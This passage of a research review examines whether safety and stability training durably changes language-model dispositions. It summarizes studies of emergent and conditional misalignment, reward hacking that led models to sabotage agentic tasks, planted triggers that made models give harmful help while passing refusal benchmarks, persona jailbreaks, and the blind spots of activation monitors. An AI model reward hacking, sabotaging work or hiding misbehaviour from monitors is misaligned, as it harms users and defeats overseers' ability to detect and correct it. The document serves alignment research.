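In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good behavior can spread from narrow training, as emergent misalignment does. They wrote realistic conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, across 12 fields. They replaced 5% of the data in an ordinary reinforcement learning run with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the trait being tested. A baseline model received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

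Jagadeesh and colleagues tested both models on 53 other evaluations, including ones on deception, reward hacking and health advice. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average advantage across all 53 was 9.1 points. The difference was statistically significant on 30, and the trait-trained model was significantly worse on 3.

They also trained a model whose special data came only from health conversations. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for avoiding reward hacking on programming tasks that cannot be solved honestly rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

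In a further control, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the trait. None of the ten representative evaluations improved significantly, whereas seven did with the trait reward. Exposure to difficult situations was therefore not enough, and the improvement depended on which answers the training reinforced.

To test whether the traits persisted under pressure, the researchers added prompts telling the models to adopt a harmful persona. On five health evaluations, a persona that gives bad medical advice lowered the baseline model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144 and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. A helpful medical persona raised both models' scores by nearly the same amount, so the trait-trained model did not resist the harmful persona simply by ignoring all persona prompts.

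They then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The trait-trained model learned much of the bad behavior. Its score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, fell by 0.31, compared with 0.35 for a model without trait training. But its score on a general misalignment test fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the other model. Removing the persona subspace in Nadaf's experiment had blocked both the narrow bad advice and the broad misalignment. Trait training prevented most of the broad misalignment but left much of the narrow behavior, which is what we would expect if it had made a harmful character harder to activate.

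However, the comparison model in the fine-tuning experiment had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that any long reinforcement learning run might entrench behavior in the same way. The persona-prompt experiment used the matched baseline, so it is better evidence for the effect of the traits themselves.

Jagadeesh and colleagues interpret their results in terms of shared traits and personas, but the evidence for shared traits is also behavioral. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment evaluations were weakly correlated (0.107 on average), and one common factor explained 28% of the variation. Newer models may be better at many things at once, which could produce a common factor across generations without a corresponding trait inside any one model. The researchers leave to future work how the traits are represented and how those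 representations change during training.

### Which internal measurements exist

The next table sets the evidence for each method beside the measurement that would do most to show whether training changed a disposition.

| Training | Evidence for a lasting or internal change | Most useful missing measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Output consistency | Activation distance between clean and wrapped prompts, which grew in one 4B model | Projections on the sycophancy vector for both prompts, before and after training |
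| Activation consistency | Patching before training in one 2B model; a smaller activation distance in one 4B model | Whether the remaining distance lies along the sycophancy or refusal direction |
| Character training | Classifier scores and choices between traits | Persona vectors before and after training, with steering back toward the old assistant |
| Training on reasons | Misalignment rates in fictional scenarios and automated audits | Position on the Assistant Axis when only the AI's name changes |
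| Beneficial traits | Benchmarks, harmful persona prompts and later harmful fine-tuning | Activity of the toxic persona feature under the harmful prompts, compared with the matched baseline |

Outside researchers cannot record the activations of Claude or the OpenAI models, so the companies would have to make these measurements themselves. OpenAI researchers could use persona features, as they have already done to study GPT-4o.

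Maiya and colleagues released the weights of the character-trained models, so outsiders could study them now. Anthropic extracted persona vectors from the same versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and public sparse autoencoders exist for closely related models. The 11 characters can also serve as controls for one another, since they were trained with the same procedure on similar amounts of data.

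A researcher could run the original, flourishing and mathematical models on the same pushy conversations and measure their projections on the original model's sycophancy vector. If only the flourishing model's projection is lower, the content of its constitution probably caused the shift. Steering that model back along the vector should then restore the sycophancy. If it does not, the sycophancy direction may only have rotated during training, and the researcher should extract it again from the flourishing model. Maiya and colleagues trained with LoRA, so the doubts that Drake and Eberstadt's results raise about LoRA apply here too.

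## Testing the trained model on unfamiliar inputs

Developers often test a stability-trained model on prompts similar to its training prompts. All three accounts of what training changes predict good behavior on these prompts, but their predictions differ for prompts on which the training gave no direct guidance. Tests on unfamiliar inputs therefore provide evidence about a model's dispositions even when nobody can record its activations.

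### Building held-out conditions

A useful test set includes entire kinds of manipulation and task formats that were held out of stability training, as well as cues that resemble harmful data from earlier in the model's training. The table shows what each account predicts for these conditions.

| Held-out condition | Surface account | Reweighting account | Restructuring account |
|---|---|---|---|
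| A kind of pressure absent from training | The model gives way about as often as before training | The model holds firm unless the pressure itself makes a more pliable character likely | The model holds firm if the pressure acts through the mechanism that training changed |
| A new task format, such as work with software tools after training on chat | Old behavior returns | Good behavior holds unless the format suggests a different character | Good behavior holds if the changed mechanism also operates in the new format |
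| A cue from earlier harmful training | Old behavior returns if the cue makes the prompt unlike the good training data | A bad character returns, and it misbehaves on subjects unrelated to the cue | The cue has little effect if training rebuilt what it used to activate |

The bottom row needs a control that published tests often lack. A prompt with a cue from the harmful data usually also looks unlike the good data, so the model may misbehave either because its good behavior covers only familiar prompts or because the cue led it to adopt a bad character. Prompts that resemble neither dataset can separate these explanations, because only the first predicts misbehavior on them.

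Some cues change any model's behavior, so the researcher should pair each prompt containing a cue with a matched prompt without it, and give both to the trained model, the earlier checkpoint and the harmless control. Detecting rare failures takes many samples. After 40 good answers in a row, the true failure rate could still be about 7%, because the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 good answers in a row.

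### New kinds of pressure

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, ran one of the few such tests on actual stability training. They studied a failure in which a prompt lists individually harmless biographical facts about a notorious person and the model starts to answer as that person. They trained Gemma-3-27B on 200 such prompts about Hitler, mixed with 200 ordinary examples. The training target was the answer the model itself gave when the prompt left out the biographical facts. They then tested the model on 44 historical and fictional figures, 43 of whom did not appear in training.

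Output consistency training stopped the model from adopting any of these identities and preserved its behavior with benign figures. A new method that matches activations inside the feed-forward blocks also stopped the adoption, but it made answers worse when the figure was benign. Activation consistency training worked for only some figures.

This is good evidence against a rule tied to one person, but all 44 tests use the same kind of manipulation. Transfer between different kinds of manipulation was less even. Output training on jailbreaks alone also reduced sycophancy, and training on sycophancy with the feed-forward method improved resistance to jailbreaks. In another test, a user repeatedly rejects the model's answer for up to 20 turns, and the model's replies come to resemble distress. Output training nearly eliminated these replies, but all three methods that match internal states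 made them more common than in the untrained model, even though the researchers had trained on this failure. Training can therefore make a model steadier against one kind of pressure and less steady against another, which an average over all kinds would hide.

### New task formats

Developers do much of their safety training on chat, while many users now give models tools and let them act over many steps. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) argues, from theory and experiments, that the relationship between a task and its safe execution can be more complex than that between the task and its execution. A model may therefore learn to carry out an unseen task, but not safely. It may also stay safe on new runs of a familiar task and still be unsafe on a new task. The held-out set should therefore consist of tasks that were not used in training, since new runs of the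 training tasks would overstate the model's safety on unfamiliar ones.

The best-known failure of this kind appears in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025). *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. The Anthropic models learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning and became broadly misaligned. The researchers then gave them ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, using a reward based on human preferences. Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic ones. For example, a model that sabotaged 30% of its agentic tasks before safety training might still sabotage 21% afterwards.

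A developer who looked only at chat scores would have concluded that the training had worked. The result fits the surface account, because the models behaved well much more often on prompts like those in training than elsewhere. But the agentic evaluations, which included realistic coding sessions, probably also resembled the tasks on which the models had learned to hack, so they may have cued the bad behavior. Testing the models on agentic tasks far from programming would help show whether they did.

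*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the same result to argue that developers neglect one assumption in particular, that good behavior learned in chat will carry over when the model runs inside a scaffold, the software that supplies it with tools and memory. The assumption sometimes holds. *SIGMA* (2026) describes training on single-turn dilemmas that made models safer in multi-step agentic tests, much as the ethical advice data did for Claude in the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues. But training with only one of *SIGMA*'s two rewards reduced harm on one agentic benchmark and had no effect on another.

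Agentic tests can also give better results than chat tests would suggest. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) scored models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, where the danger comes from careless actions rather than harmful requests. Models trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of their safety gains, although the authors had expected the large losses common in chat. Since the test format can change the result in either direction, it makes sense to report each format separately.

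### Cues that bring misalignment back

In conditional misalignment, a model behaves well on standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt contains cues from its harmful training data. Dubiński and colleagues studied it with the remedies developers use against emergent misalignment. Their standard test has eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and they sampled 100 answers to each.

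**Mixing in good data.** The researchers generated recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. GPT-4o, fine-tuned on a mixture with 20% poisoned recipes, gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA. When the questions had a fishing theme, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted quick money in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers even to ordinary questions, with only 10% poisoned recipes in the mixture.

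In another experiment, the researchers trained models on a mixture of insecure code and helpful chat answers, which look nothing alike. They then asked the standard questions with a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string. This prompt has nothing to do with security or harm, but it raised misalignment in GPT-4o from below 0.4% to 22.3% when 20% of the mixture was insecure code. More insecure code raised the average rate further, but on some questions the rate peaked at a middle proportion and then fell. A test set with only a few questions could therefore rank two models wrongly.

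**Training on good data afterwards** is the remedy closest to stability training, because a developer applies it to a finished model. The researchers first made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on insecure code, then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of good chat. Misalignment on the standard questions fell almost to zero. With the Python instruction, it was 0.41%, about ten times as high as without it. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and with a second source of good data.

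Dubiński and colleagues present this result as another case of hidden misalignment, and the original GPT-4o gives no such answers under the same instruction. But 0.41% is only about ten answers in 2,400, and the rate after mixing was more than 50 times as high. In GPT-4o, later training seems to have removed most of the conditional misalignment along with the rest of the misalignment. A different cue might have revealed more of it, and nobody can test every cue.

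In **inoculation prompting**, developers add an instruction during harmful training that asks for the bad behavior or makes it acceptable, then leave it out when the model is in use. The idea is that the instruction explains the behavior, so training is less likely to make the model bad in general. In a related case, training on the insecure code presented as teaching material had seemed harmless on the standard questions. But GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions had a similar classroom framing. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

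The table gives the rates with and without cues.

| Harmful data and remedy | Model | Cue | Misaligned without cue (%) | Misaligned with cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisoned fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | Fishing or sea theme | 0 | 1.4 to 8.7 on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
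| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Near 0 | 0.41 |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Classroom framing | Near 0 | 7.1 |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4o | Classroom framing | Near 0 | 0.3 |
| Answers matching Hitler's biography, with inoculation | GPT-4.1 | The inoculation prompt | 6 | 13 |

The last row understates that experiment's result. Without a system prompt, models trained with inoculation almost never claimed to be Hitler, while models trained without it did so 31% of the time. When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, which concerned unexpected roleplay characters, the inoculated models claimed to be him nearly 100% of the time. So a remedy can make a behavior stronger under the cue than it would have been without the remedy.

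### How predictable the cues are

In the Hitler experiment, prompts that shared a few words with the inoculation prompt also brought the persona back, and so did prompts that forbade unexpected characters. Results varied widely between training runs. With a harmless instruction to be funny when roleplaying, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. The same instruction also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without an inoculation prompt, so part of its effect did not come from inoculation.

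With a differently worded inoculation prompt, the persona appeared much less broadly, only when the test prompt closely matched the training prompt in meaning. This suggests that how broadly a cue triggers a persona depends on details that developers would find hard to foresee.

Evidence from other work is also mixed. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marks the harmful context with an invented token, and every test prompt containing the token raised misalignment. Prompts that negated the instruction or replaced the token with an English synonym often raised it too, by amounts that varied with the seed. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated one of the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues on a version of Qwen3-32B trained to give false answers to trivia questions. Harmless cues produced only 3 misaligned answers out of 721. The original experiment also found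 a low rate for that model and dataset, so the replication supports the claim that the effect varies between models.

Keeping good and bad training data apart does not avoid the problem, because a model trained only on bad data can still become misaligned mainly in response to a cue. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained models only on harmful advice, always with a request to put the answer between two markers. Without that request, 0.0% to 1.0% of answers were misaligned. With it, 12.2% to 22.8% were, about the same as in models trained on the harmful advice without markers.

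Two changes to inoculation reduced the leftover misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false trivia answers under an inoculation prompt that asks for them. When another model had written the answers, the prompt brought out misalignment 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and harmless or opposite prompts had no effect. In a similar experiment, Qwen3-32B did not benefit from training on its own answers. Adding written reasoning to the training data lowered the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. Empty reasoning sections alone lowered it to 6.3%, so part of the drop came from the format. These results may help explain why Anthropic found that inoculation cut misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own reinforcement learning, where models write their own training answers and reason before answering. However, Anthropic tested without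 the inoculation prompt, so its figure does not show how the models behave when a similar prompt appears.

### What a returning behavior says about the accounts

When a cue appears, the misbehavior extends well beyond the cue's subject. A model trained on insecure code gives harmful advice and endorses extreme views when asked to format an answer as Python. A stored character would produce such broad misbehavior. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reduces prediction error in two ways, by shifting the model's general tendencies and by attaching tendencies to particular contexts. The remedies mostly undo the general shift.

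Under the persona selection model, Bayes' rule can describe this. Suppose that, after the remedy, the bad character has a 0.1% probability in an ordinary conversation, and that the training data made a Python template 300 times as likely with the bad character as with the good one. The template then raises the odds from 1:999 to 300:999, a probability of about 23%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model could behave almost perfectly in ordinary use and often be misaligned under a cue, without having learned anything new in between.

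This supports the reweighting account more than the other two, though broad misalignment would also return if the model had learned a surface rule that covered only ordinary chat. The fishing experiment is the most informative on this point. The standard questions resembled neither the poisoned nor the safe recipes, and GPT-4o still answered them well. But GPT-4o had been a well-behaved assistant before the experiment, so its good answers on unrelated prompts may only mean that the recipes did not change its original character. The retrained insecure-code model would be a better test, since its general character had turned bad before it was trained on good data. The test would need prompts that resemble neither code nor ordinary chat.

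The corresponding experiment for stability training would first make a model sycophantic on one subject, such as investment advice, and then train it for stability on varied conversations. If the model flattered users again when investments came up, the researcher would ask it about investors' health or holidays. Flattery on those topics would suggest that the model had kept a general sycophantic persona, while flattery only about investments would suggest a narrow leftover habit.

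### Training the cue away

Consistency training can target conditional misalignment because the model answers differently when the cue is present. Gautam and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on narrow harmful data under an inoculation prompt. They then trained each model to answer prompts containing the inoculation instruction the way it answered the same prompts without the instruction. Misalignment fell to nearly zero under the inoculation prompt and stayed near zero without it. Paraphrases of the instruction and indirect references to it also stopped triggering misalignment, which is a better sign than the same result for the original prompt, because the training used that prompt directly.

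Each trained model gave only 40 answers per condition, five to each of eight questions, so leftover behavior that appears in a few percent of answers could go unnoticed in any one model. The method also requires knowing the cue, as a developer who added the inoculation prompt would. A developer whose data accidentally contained harmful examples would not know the cue, and that case would be more dangerous.

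### What activations add

The results so far are all behavioral. They show that cues can still trigger the bad behavior, but not which representations produce it. Two studies examined the model's internal representations.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, asked why some system prompts bring misalignment back and others don't. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five kinds of bad advice under an inoculation prompt. On average, the 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. Other prompts produced rates in between.

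For each test prompt, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token, before the model had written anything, and computed its cosine similarity to the average activation over the inoculated training examples. They also used a separate model that turns text into vectors to measure how similar the test prompt's wording was to the inoculation prompt's. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and how often a prompt brought back the trained behavior. They added a second behavior, writing in capital letters, to check that the result was not specific to misalignment.

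| Behavior | Model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Two prompts with little wording in common can put a model in nearly the same internal state, so a test set that looks varied to a person may produce only a few distinct states in the model. If a harmful context is already known, a researcher could rank thousands of candidate prompts by how similar their internal states are to the one it produces, then sample responses to the closest prompts. Kwon and colleagues point out that their evidence is correlational, so the shared state may accompany the misbehavior without causing it.

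In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a trigger into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the models on 500 examples with a rare word or short phrase before the question and a malicious answer, plus 500 examples with the same questions, no trigger and good answers. When the trigger was present, the models' malice scores rose sharply, while their scores for other bad traits stayed low. Without it, they showed hardly any more malice than before fine-tuning. The same method worked for sycophancy and for making up facts.

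In behavioral tests, the stored character also weakened refusals. When the trigger was absent, the models with the malicious character refused at least 95% of harmful requests, so a refusal benchmark would have missed the effect. When the trigger was present and the request suited the character, they gave usable harmful help 89% and 95% of the time.

Su and colleagues then measured activations in the Qwen model. The projection on the vector for evil stayed near the baseline on prompts without the trigger and rose when the trigger was present, and answers tended to be more malicious when the projection was higher. The projection was also higher when harmful requests succeeded than when they failed. Su and colleagues interpret the vector as a control variable for character, but they describe their evidence as correlational. They averaged activations over the response, so the projection partly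 reflects the malicious text itself. Kwon and colleagues avoid this problem by taking their measurement before the response.

Neither study removed the persona direction from the model's activations to see whether a cue would still cause misalignment. If the misalignment disappeared, the cue would be working through a stored character, as the reweighting account predicts. If it persisted, the cue would be working in some other way, and a monitor that tracked only the persona direction could miss the misalignment. Nadaf removed the persona subspace after harmful training, which cut misalignment by about a third, but used prompts without such cues.

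Activations can also show how training against a cue works. Gautam and colleagues report that the three methods matching internal states all act through one linear pathway in the residual stream, while output training uses a distinct direction. This agrees with Irpan and colleagues' finding that output training moved activations on clean and wrapped prompts further apart. Output training was also the only method that removed the distress replies, so the direction it learns may suit problems that develop over a long conversation, though the study does not establish this.

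### Predicting spread from the training domain

Testing every unfamiliar input is impossible, so it would help to predict a model's behavior outside the training domain from its behavior inside it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relationship between the two. They fine-tuned five open models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or on sycophantic answers about law or medicine, and measured how often each model showed the same behavior on other topics. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data, the number of training passes and other settings so that some models learned the behavior weakly and others strongly.

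The two rates lie close to a straight line after a probit transformation. The probit of a rate $p$, written $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in the training domain and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another domain, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

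The slope $\beta$ describes how strongly the behavior spreads as the model learns it better, and the intercept $\alpha$ sets the level. For each pair of domains, the five models fell on roughly the same line, although they came from four families and one isn't a transformer. Changing the learning rate or training duration moved a model along the line. Varying weight decay, which keeps weights small, or the rank of a LoRA add-on changed the slope by at most 0.13 in Qwen2.5-14B.

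**Updating only some layers.** The slope did change when the researchers updated just three consecutive layers. For the spread of unsafe advice from medicine to home repair, it was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. A worked example needs an intercept, so take an invented value of −0.5 for both. Suppose that a model gives unsafe medical advice 97.7% of the time, which has a probit of 2. The two predictions are

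$$-0.5 + 0.63 \times 2 = 0.76 \quad\text{and}\quad -0.5 + 0.37 \times 2 = 0.24.$$

As rates, these predictions are 78% unsafe home-repair advice after training the early layers and 59% after training the late ones. At a medical rate of 50%, both predictions are 31%. At a medical rate of 16%, the prediction is lower for early-layer training (13%) than for late-layer training (19%). A shallower slope therefore reduces spread only once the model has learned the behavior well.

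The researchers paired runs that trained early layers with runs that trained late layers and had nearly the same misbehavior rate in the training domain. Across 1,450 comparisons, the misbehavior rate in other domains was lower with late-layer training than with early-layer training, by a median of only 2 percentage points. The median reduction was 28 points in the 376 comparisons where both models misbehaved at least half the time in the training domain.

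**Sycophancy is an exception.** Early-layer and late-layer training gave about the same line for sycophancy, close to $p_{\text{out}} = p_{\text{in}}$. A model that flattered users on legal questions 80% of the time would also flatter them on financial questions about 80% of the time. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalizes more easily, so the model behaves on other topics as if they were part of the training domain.

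When the researchers fitted the line on four models and predicted the fifth, the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviors. That is accurate enough to warn of a large problem, but not to confirm that a rate is low. Seven of the 50 predictions for unsafe advice were worse than guessing the model's average. The measured rate also depends on how the judge defines misalignment. Under a stricter definition, 4.3% of the same answers counted as unsafe instead of 25.4%, although the relationship remained roughly linear.

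Activation steering did not reproduce the effect of depth. Steering Qwen2.5-14B toward unsafe advice worked best at middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend from early to late layers. So the layer where a persona vector steers best is a poor guide to which layers to train.

### What the line suggests for stability training

Mukherjee and colleagues did not test stability training. They trained two bad personas, unsafe and sycophantic, and the unfamiliar inputs covered new topics but no new kinds of pressure or cues. In the sycophancy data, for example, users stated a mistaken belief about law or medicine. Finding that sycophancy spreads from law to finance does not show what happens when a user argues for 20 turns or pleads.

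If scores on familiar and unfamiliar pressure did follow a line for stability, developers could compare methods more fairly. Suppose one method raises stability from 80% to 95% on familiar pressure and from 50% to 65% on unfamiliar pressure. Another method trained for longer might reach the same two scores by moving further along the same line. To show that a method generalizes better, a developer would need to run each method several times at different strengths and find that it scores higher on unfamiliar pressure when the methods score the same on familiar pressure.

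A developer of stability training wants the learned behavior to spread, whereas the paper treats the spread of unsafe advice as the problem. If depth affected steadiness as it affects unsafe advice, training only the last layers would be a mistake. The exception for sycophancy gives reason to doubt that depth would matter much for resistance to flattery. The small experiment by Irpan and colleagues is consistent with this, since activation training worked almost as well against sycophancy when it was restricted to the later layers. But LoRA and full fine-tuning behaved differently in Drake and Eberstadt's result on insecure code, so the same pattern may not hold for every kind of data.

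The rates used to fit the line also come from ordinary prompts. A model with strong conditional misalignment could match the line's prediction and still misbehave in a fifth of its answers when the prompt contains a Python template. Fitting a separate line to prompts with such cues would show whether more stability training lowers both rates together. If it lowered only the rate without cues, the extra training would only be making the problem harder to find.

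## Monitoring persona activations during training and in use

A test on unfamiliar inputs covers only the inputs that someone thought to include. A monitor tracks a model's activations during training or use and raises an alarm when they leave their normal range. Anthropic proposed persona vectors for both settings, because a vector that becomes more active can reveal a shift in the model's character during training or within one conversation. In use, a monitor could also catch conditional misalignment that standard tests miss, if the cue that triggers it moves the activations along a direction the monitor tracks.

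### Building a monitor

1. The researcher chooses one or more directions, such as the persona vector for sycophancy, and a layer at which to read them.
2. For each response, the researcher averages the activations over its tokens and projects the average onto each direction.
3. The researcher does this for many conversations in which the model behaved well and sets a threshold that few of them pass, such as the 99th percentile.
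4. On a separate set of good and bad conversations, the researcher counts the bad ones below the threshold (missed cases) and the good ones above it (false alarms).

Testing the threshold requires new conversations because a threshold fits the data used to set it better than other data. Conversations in which the model behaves badly are hard to collect, so researchers often produce them with system prompts or harmful fine-tuning. The measured rate of missed cases then applies to these artificial failures, and real ones may look different.

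Serious failures are rare in ordinary use, so most alarms can be false even when a monitor is accurate. Let $b$ be the share of conversations that are bad, $d$ the share of bad ones that the monitor flags, and $f$ the share of good ones that it flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model holds 100,000 conversations a day and gives in to manipulation in 100 of them, so $b$ is 0.1%. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad conversations and 1% of the good ones raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 8% of its alarms are correct. A stricter threshold might lower the two rates to 60% and 0.1%. About 38% of the alarms would then be correct, but the monitor would miss 40 of the 100 failures.

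An alarm from a probe is more useful as a reason to look closer than as a conclusion. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) note in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* that developers mostly use a low-compute probe to trigger a classifier that needs more compute.

### The Assistant Axis

These steps assume that the researcher knows which trait to watch. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead measured how close a model is to its default assistant character, whatever other character might replace it. They studied the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

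They drew up a list of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, with five system prompts for each. Every model answered 240 questions under each prompt, which gives 1,200 responses per role. A language model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role with at least ten suitable responses, the researchers averaged the activations over the response tokens to get a role vector. They then recorded the default assistant on the same questions, with neutral system prompts or none. The Assistant Axis at layer $\ell$ is the difference

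$$v_\ell = \bar a_\ell^{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\bar a_\ell^{\,r},$$

where $R$ is the set of fully played roles and each $\bar a$ is an average activation.

A similar direction emerges without reference to the assistant. Lu and colleagues found that the direction along which the role vectors vary most has evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The default assistant lay almost at the far end of the evaluator side. This direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis at the middle layer of every model.

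Steering models along the axis changes their behavior. When Lu and colleagues moved Qwen away from the assistant end and told it to act as an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the assistant end made the models give fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona. Without steering, those jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, while the same questions without a jailbreak drew harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. The steered models usually still answered, but one that had suggested destroying a company's equipment before steering suggested a boycott afterward.

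The axis from the chat models also worked in two base models. When steered toward the assistant end, they completed "My job is to" more often with the work of a therapist or consultant and less often with a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues infer that the assistant mostly inherits its place on the axis from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, later. This inference is close to the reweighting account.

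### Which conversations cause drift

Persona drift is a model's movement away from its usual character during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had other language models play the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three target models stayed near the assistant end while they helped with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern held with each of the three models that played the user.

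Models stayed in character when users asked for checklists, technical explanations or edits. They drifted out of character when users disclosed emotional vulnerability, asked for a particular literary voice or pressed them to describe their own experience. The content of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The position therefore seems to depend mostly on the user's latest message, and drift seems to build up because the user's messages escalate.

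If so, ordinary requests should bring the assistant persona back, and in one case they did. A jailbreak made Qwen play a broker who arranges insider trading, and its projection dropped. After the user asked for enough general explanations, the projection returned to the assistant's range. Qwen then refused half the time when asked how to get a fake passport, although it had consistently given unethical information earlier.

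Some of the measured drift may come from the subject of the conversation. Lu and colleagues projected activations from each model's own replies, and comforting words differ from code for reasons unrelated to character. The directions that separate the roles account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat.

To test whether distance from the assistant leads to harm, the researchers opened 2,750 conversations with a role-play instruction and an unrelated question, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. The projection after the first turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the second turn. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. But the angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. A monitor that uses only this axis would miss few failures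 of this kind but would also flag harmless characters.

### Capping activations

Activation capping stops a projection from falling below a floor $\tau$. If $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, the update at one layer is

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\; 0).$$

Suppose $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, $\tau = 5$ and $h = (4, 2)$. The projection of $h$ onto $v$ is 4, which is 1 below the floor, so the update adds $v$ and gives (4.6, 2.8), whose projection is 5. An activation with a projection of 6 would not change.

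Lu and colleagues found that capping worked only when they applied it to several layers at once. The best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and they report no best setting for Gemma. Harmful replies to 1,100 persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, while scores for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction in harmful replies as roughly 50%.

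Even a 60% reduction would leave about a quarter to a third of these jailbreaks successful. The researchers chose the settings based on results from these same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the figure is probably somewhat high, but they also tested the settings on separate conversations. In one, a simulated user in distress told Llama about wanting to leave the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Llama recognized the distress and suggested contact with other people.

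Capping may harm abilities that the benchmarks did not cover. Requests for a particular literary voice cause drift, so a cap could make a model worse at fiction. The floor was also close to the assistant's average projection, so capping probably alters many ordinary replies. Anthropic, however, describes capping as a light intervention that acts only when activations leave the normal range.

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers models toward one region of persona space but "only loosely tethers them to it". Capping activations keeps a model in that region without changing its weights, so it limits drift but doesn't change the underlying disposition. The study did not examine stability training or include a more firmly tethered model for comparison. A researcher could give a model the same conversations, with identical replies, before and after stability training and measure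 whether its projection onto the assistant axis falls less after training. If it does, and if steering the trained model away from the assistant end of the axis restores the old behavior, the training has tethered the model more firmly along this axis.

### Monitoring fine-tuning with seven traits

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) check during training whether a new checkpoint has changed for the worse. They use directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of correction), sycophancy and confidence. They extract these directions from the model before fine-tuning, using opposing system prompts much as in persona vector extraction.

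Every ten training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average the activations at the last prompt token. If $\bar h^{(k)}$ is the average at checkpoint $k$ and $d_t$ is the direction for trait $t$, scaled to length 1, the drift along that trait is

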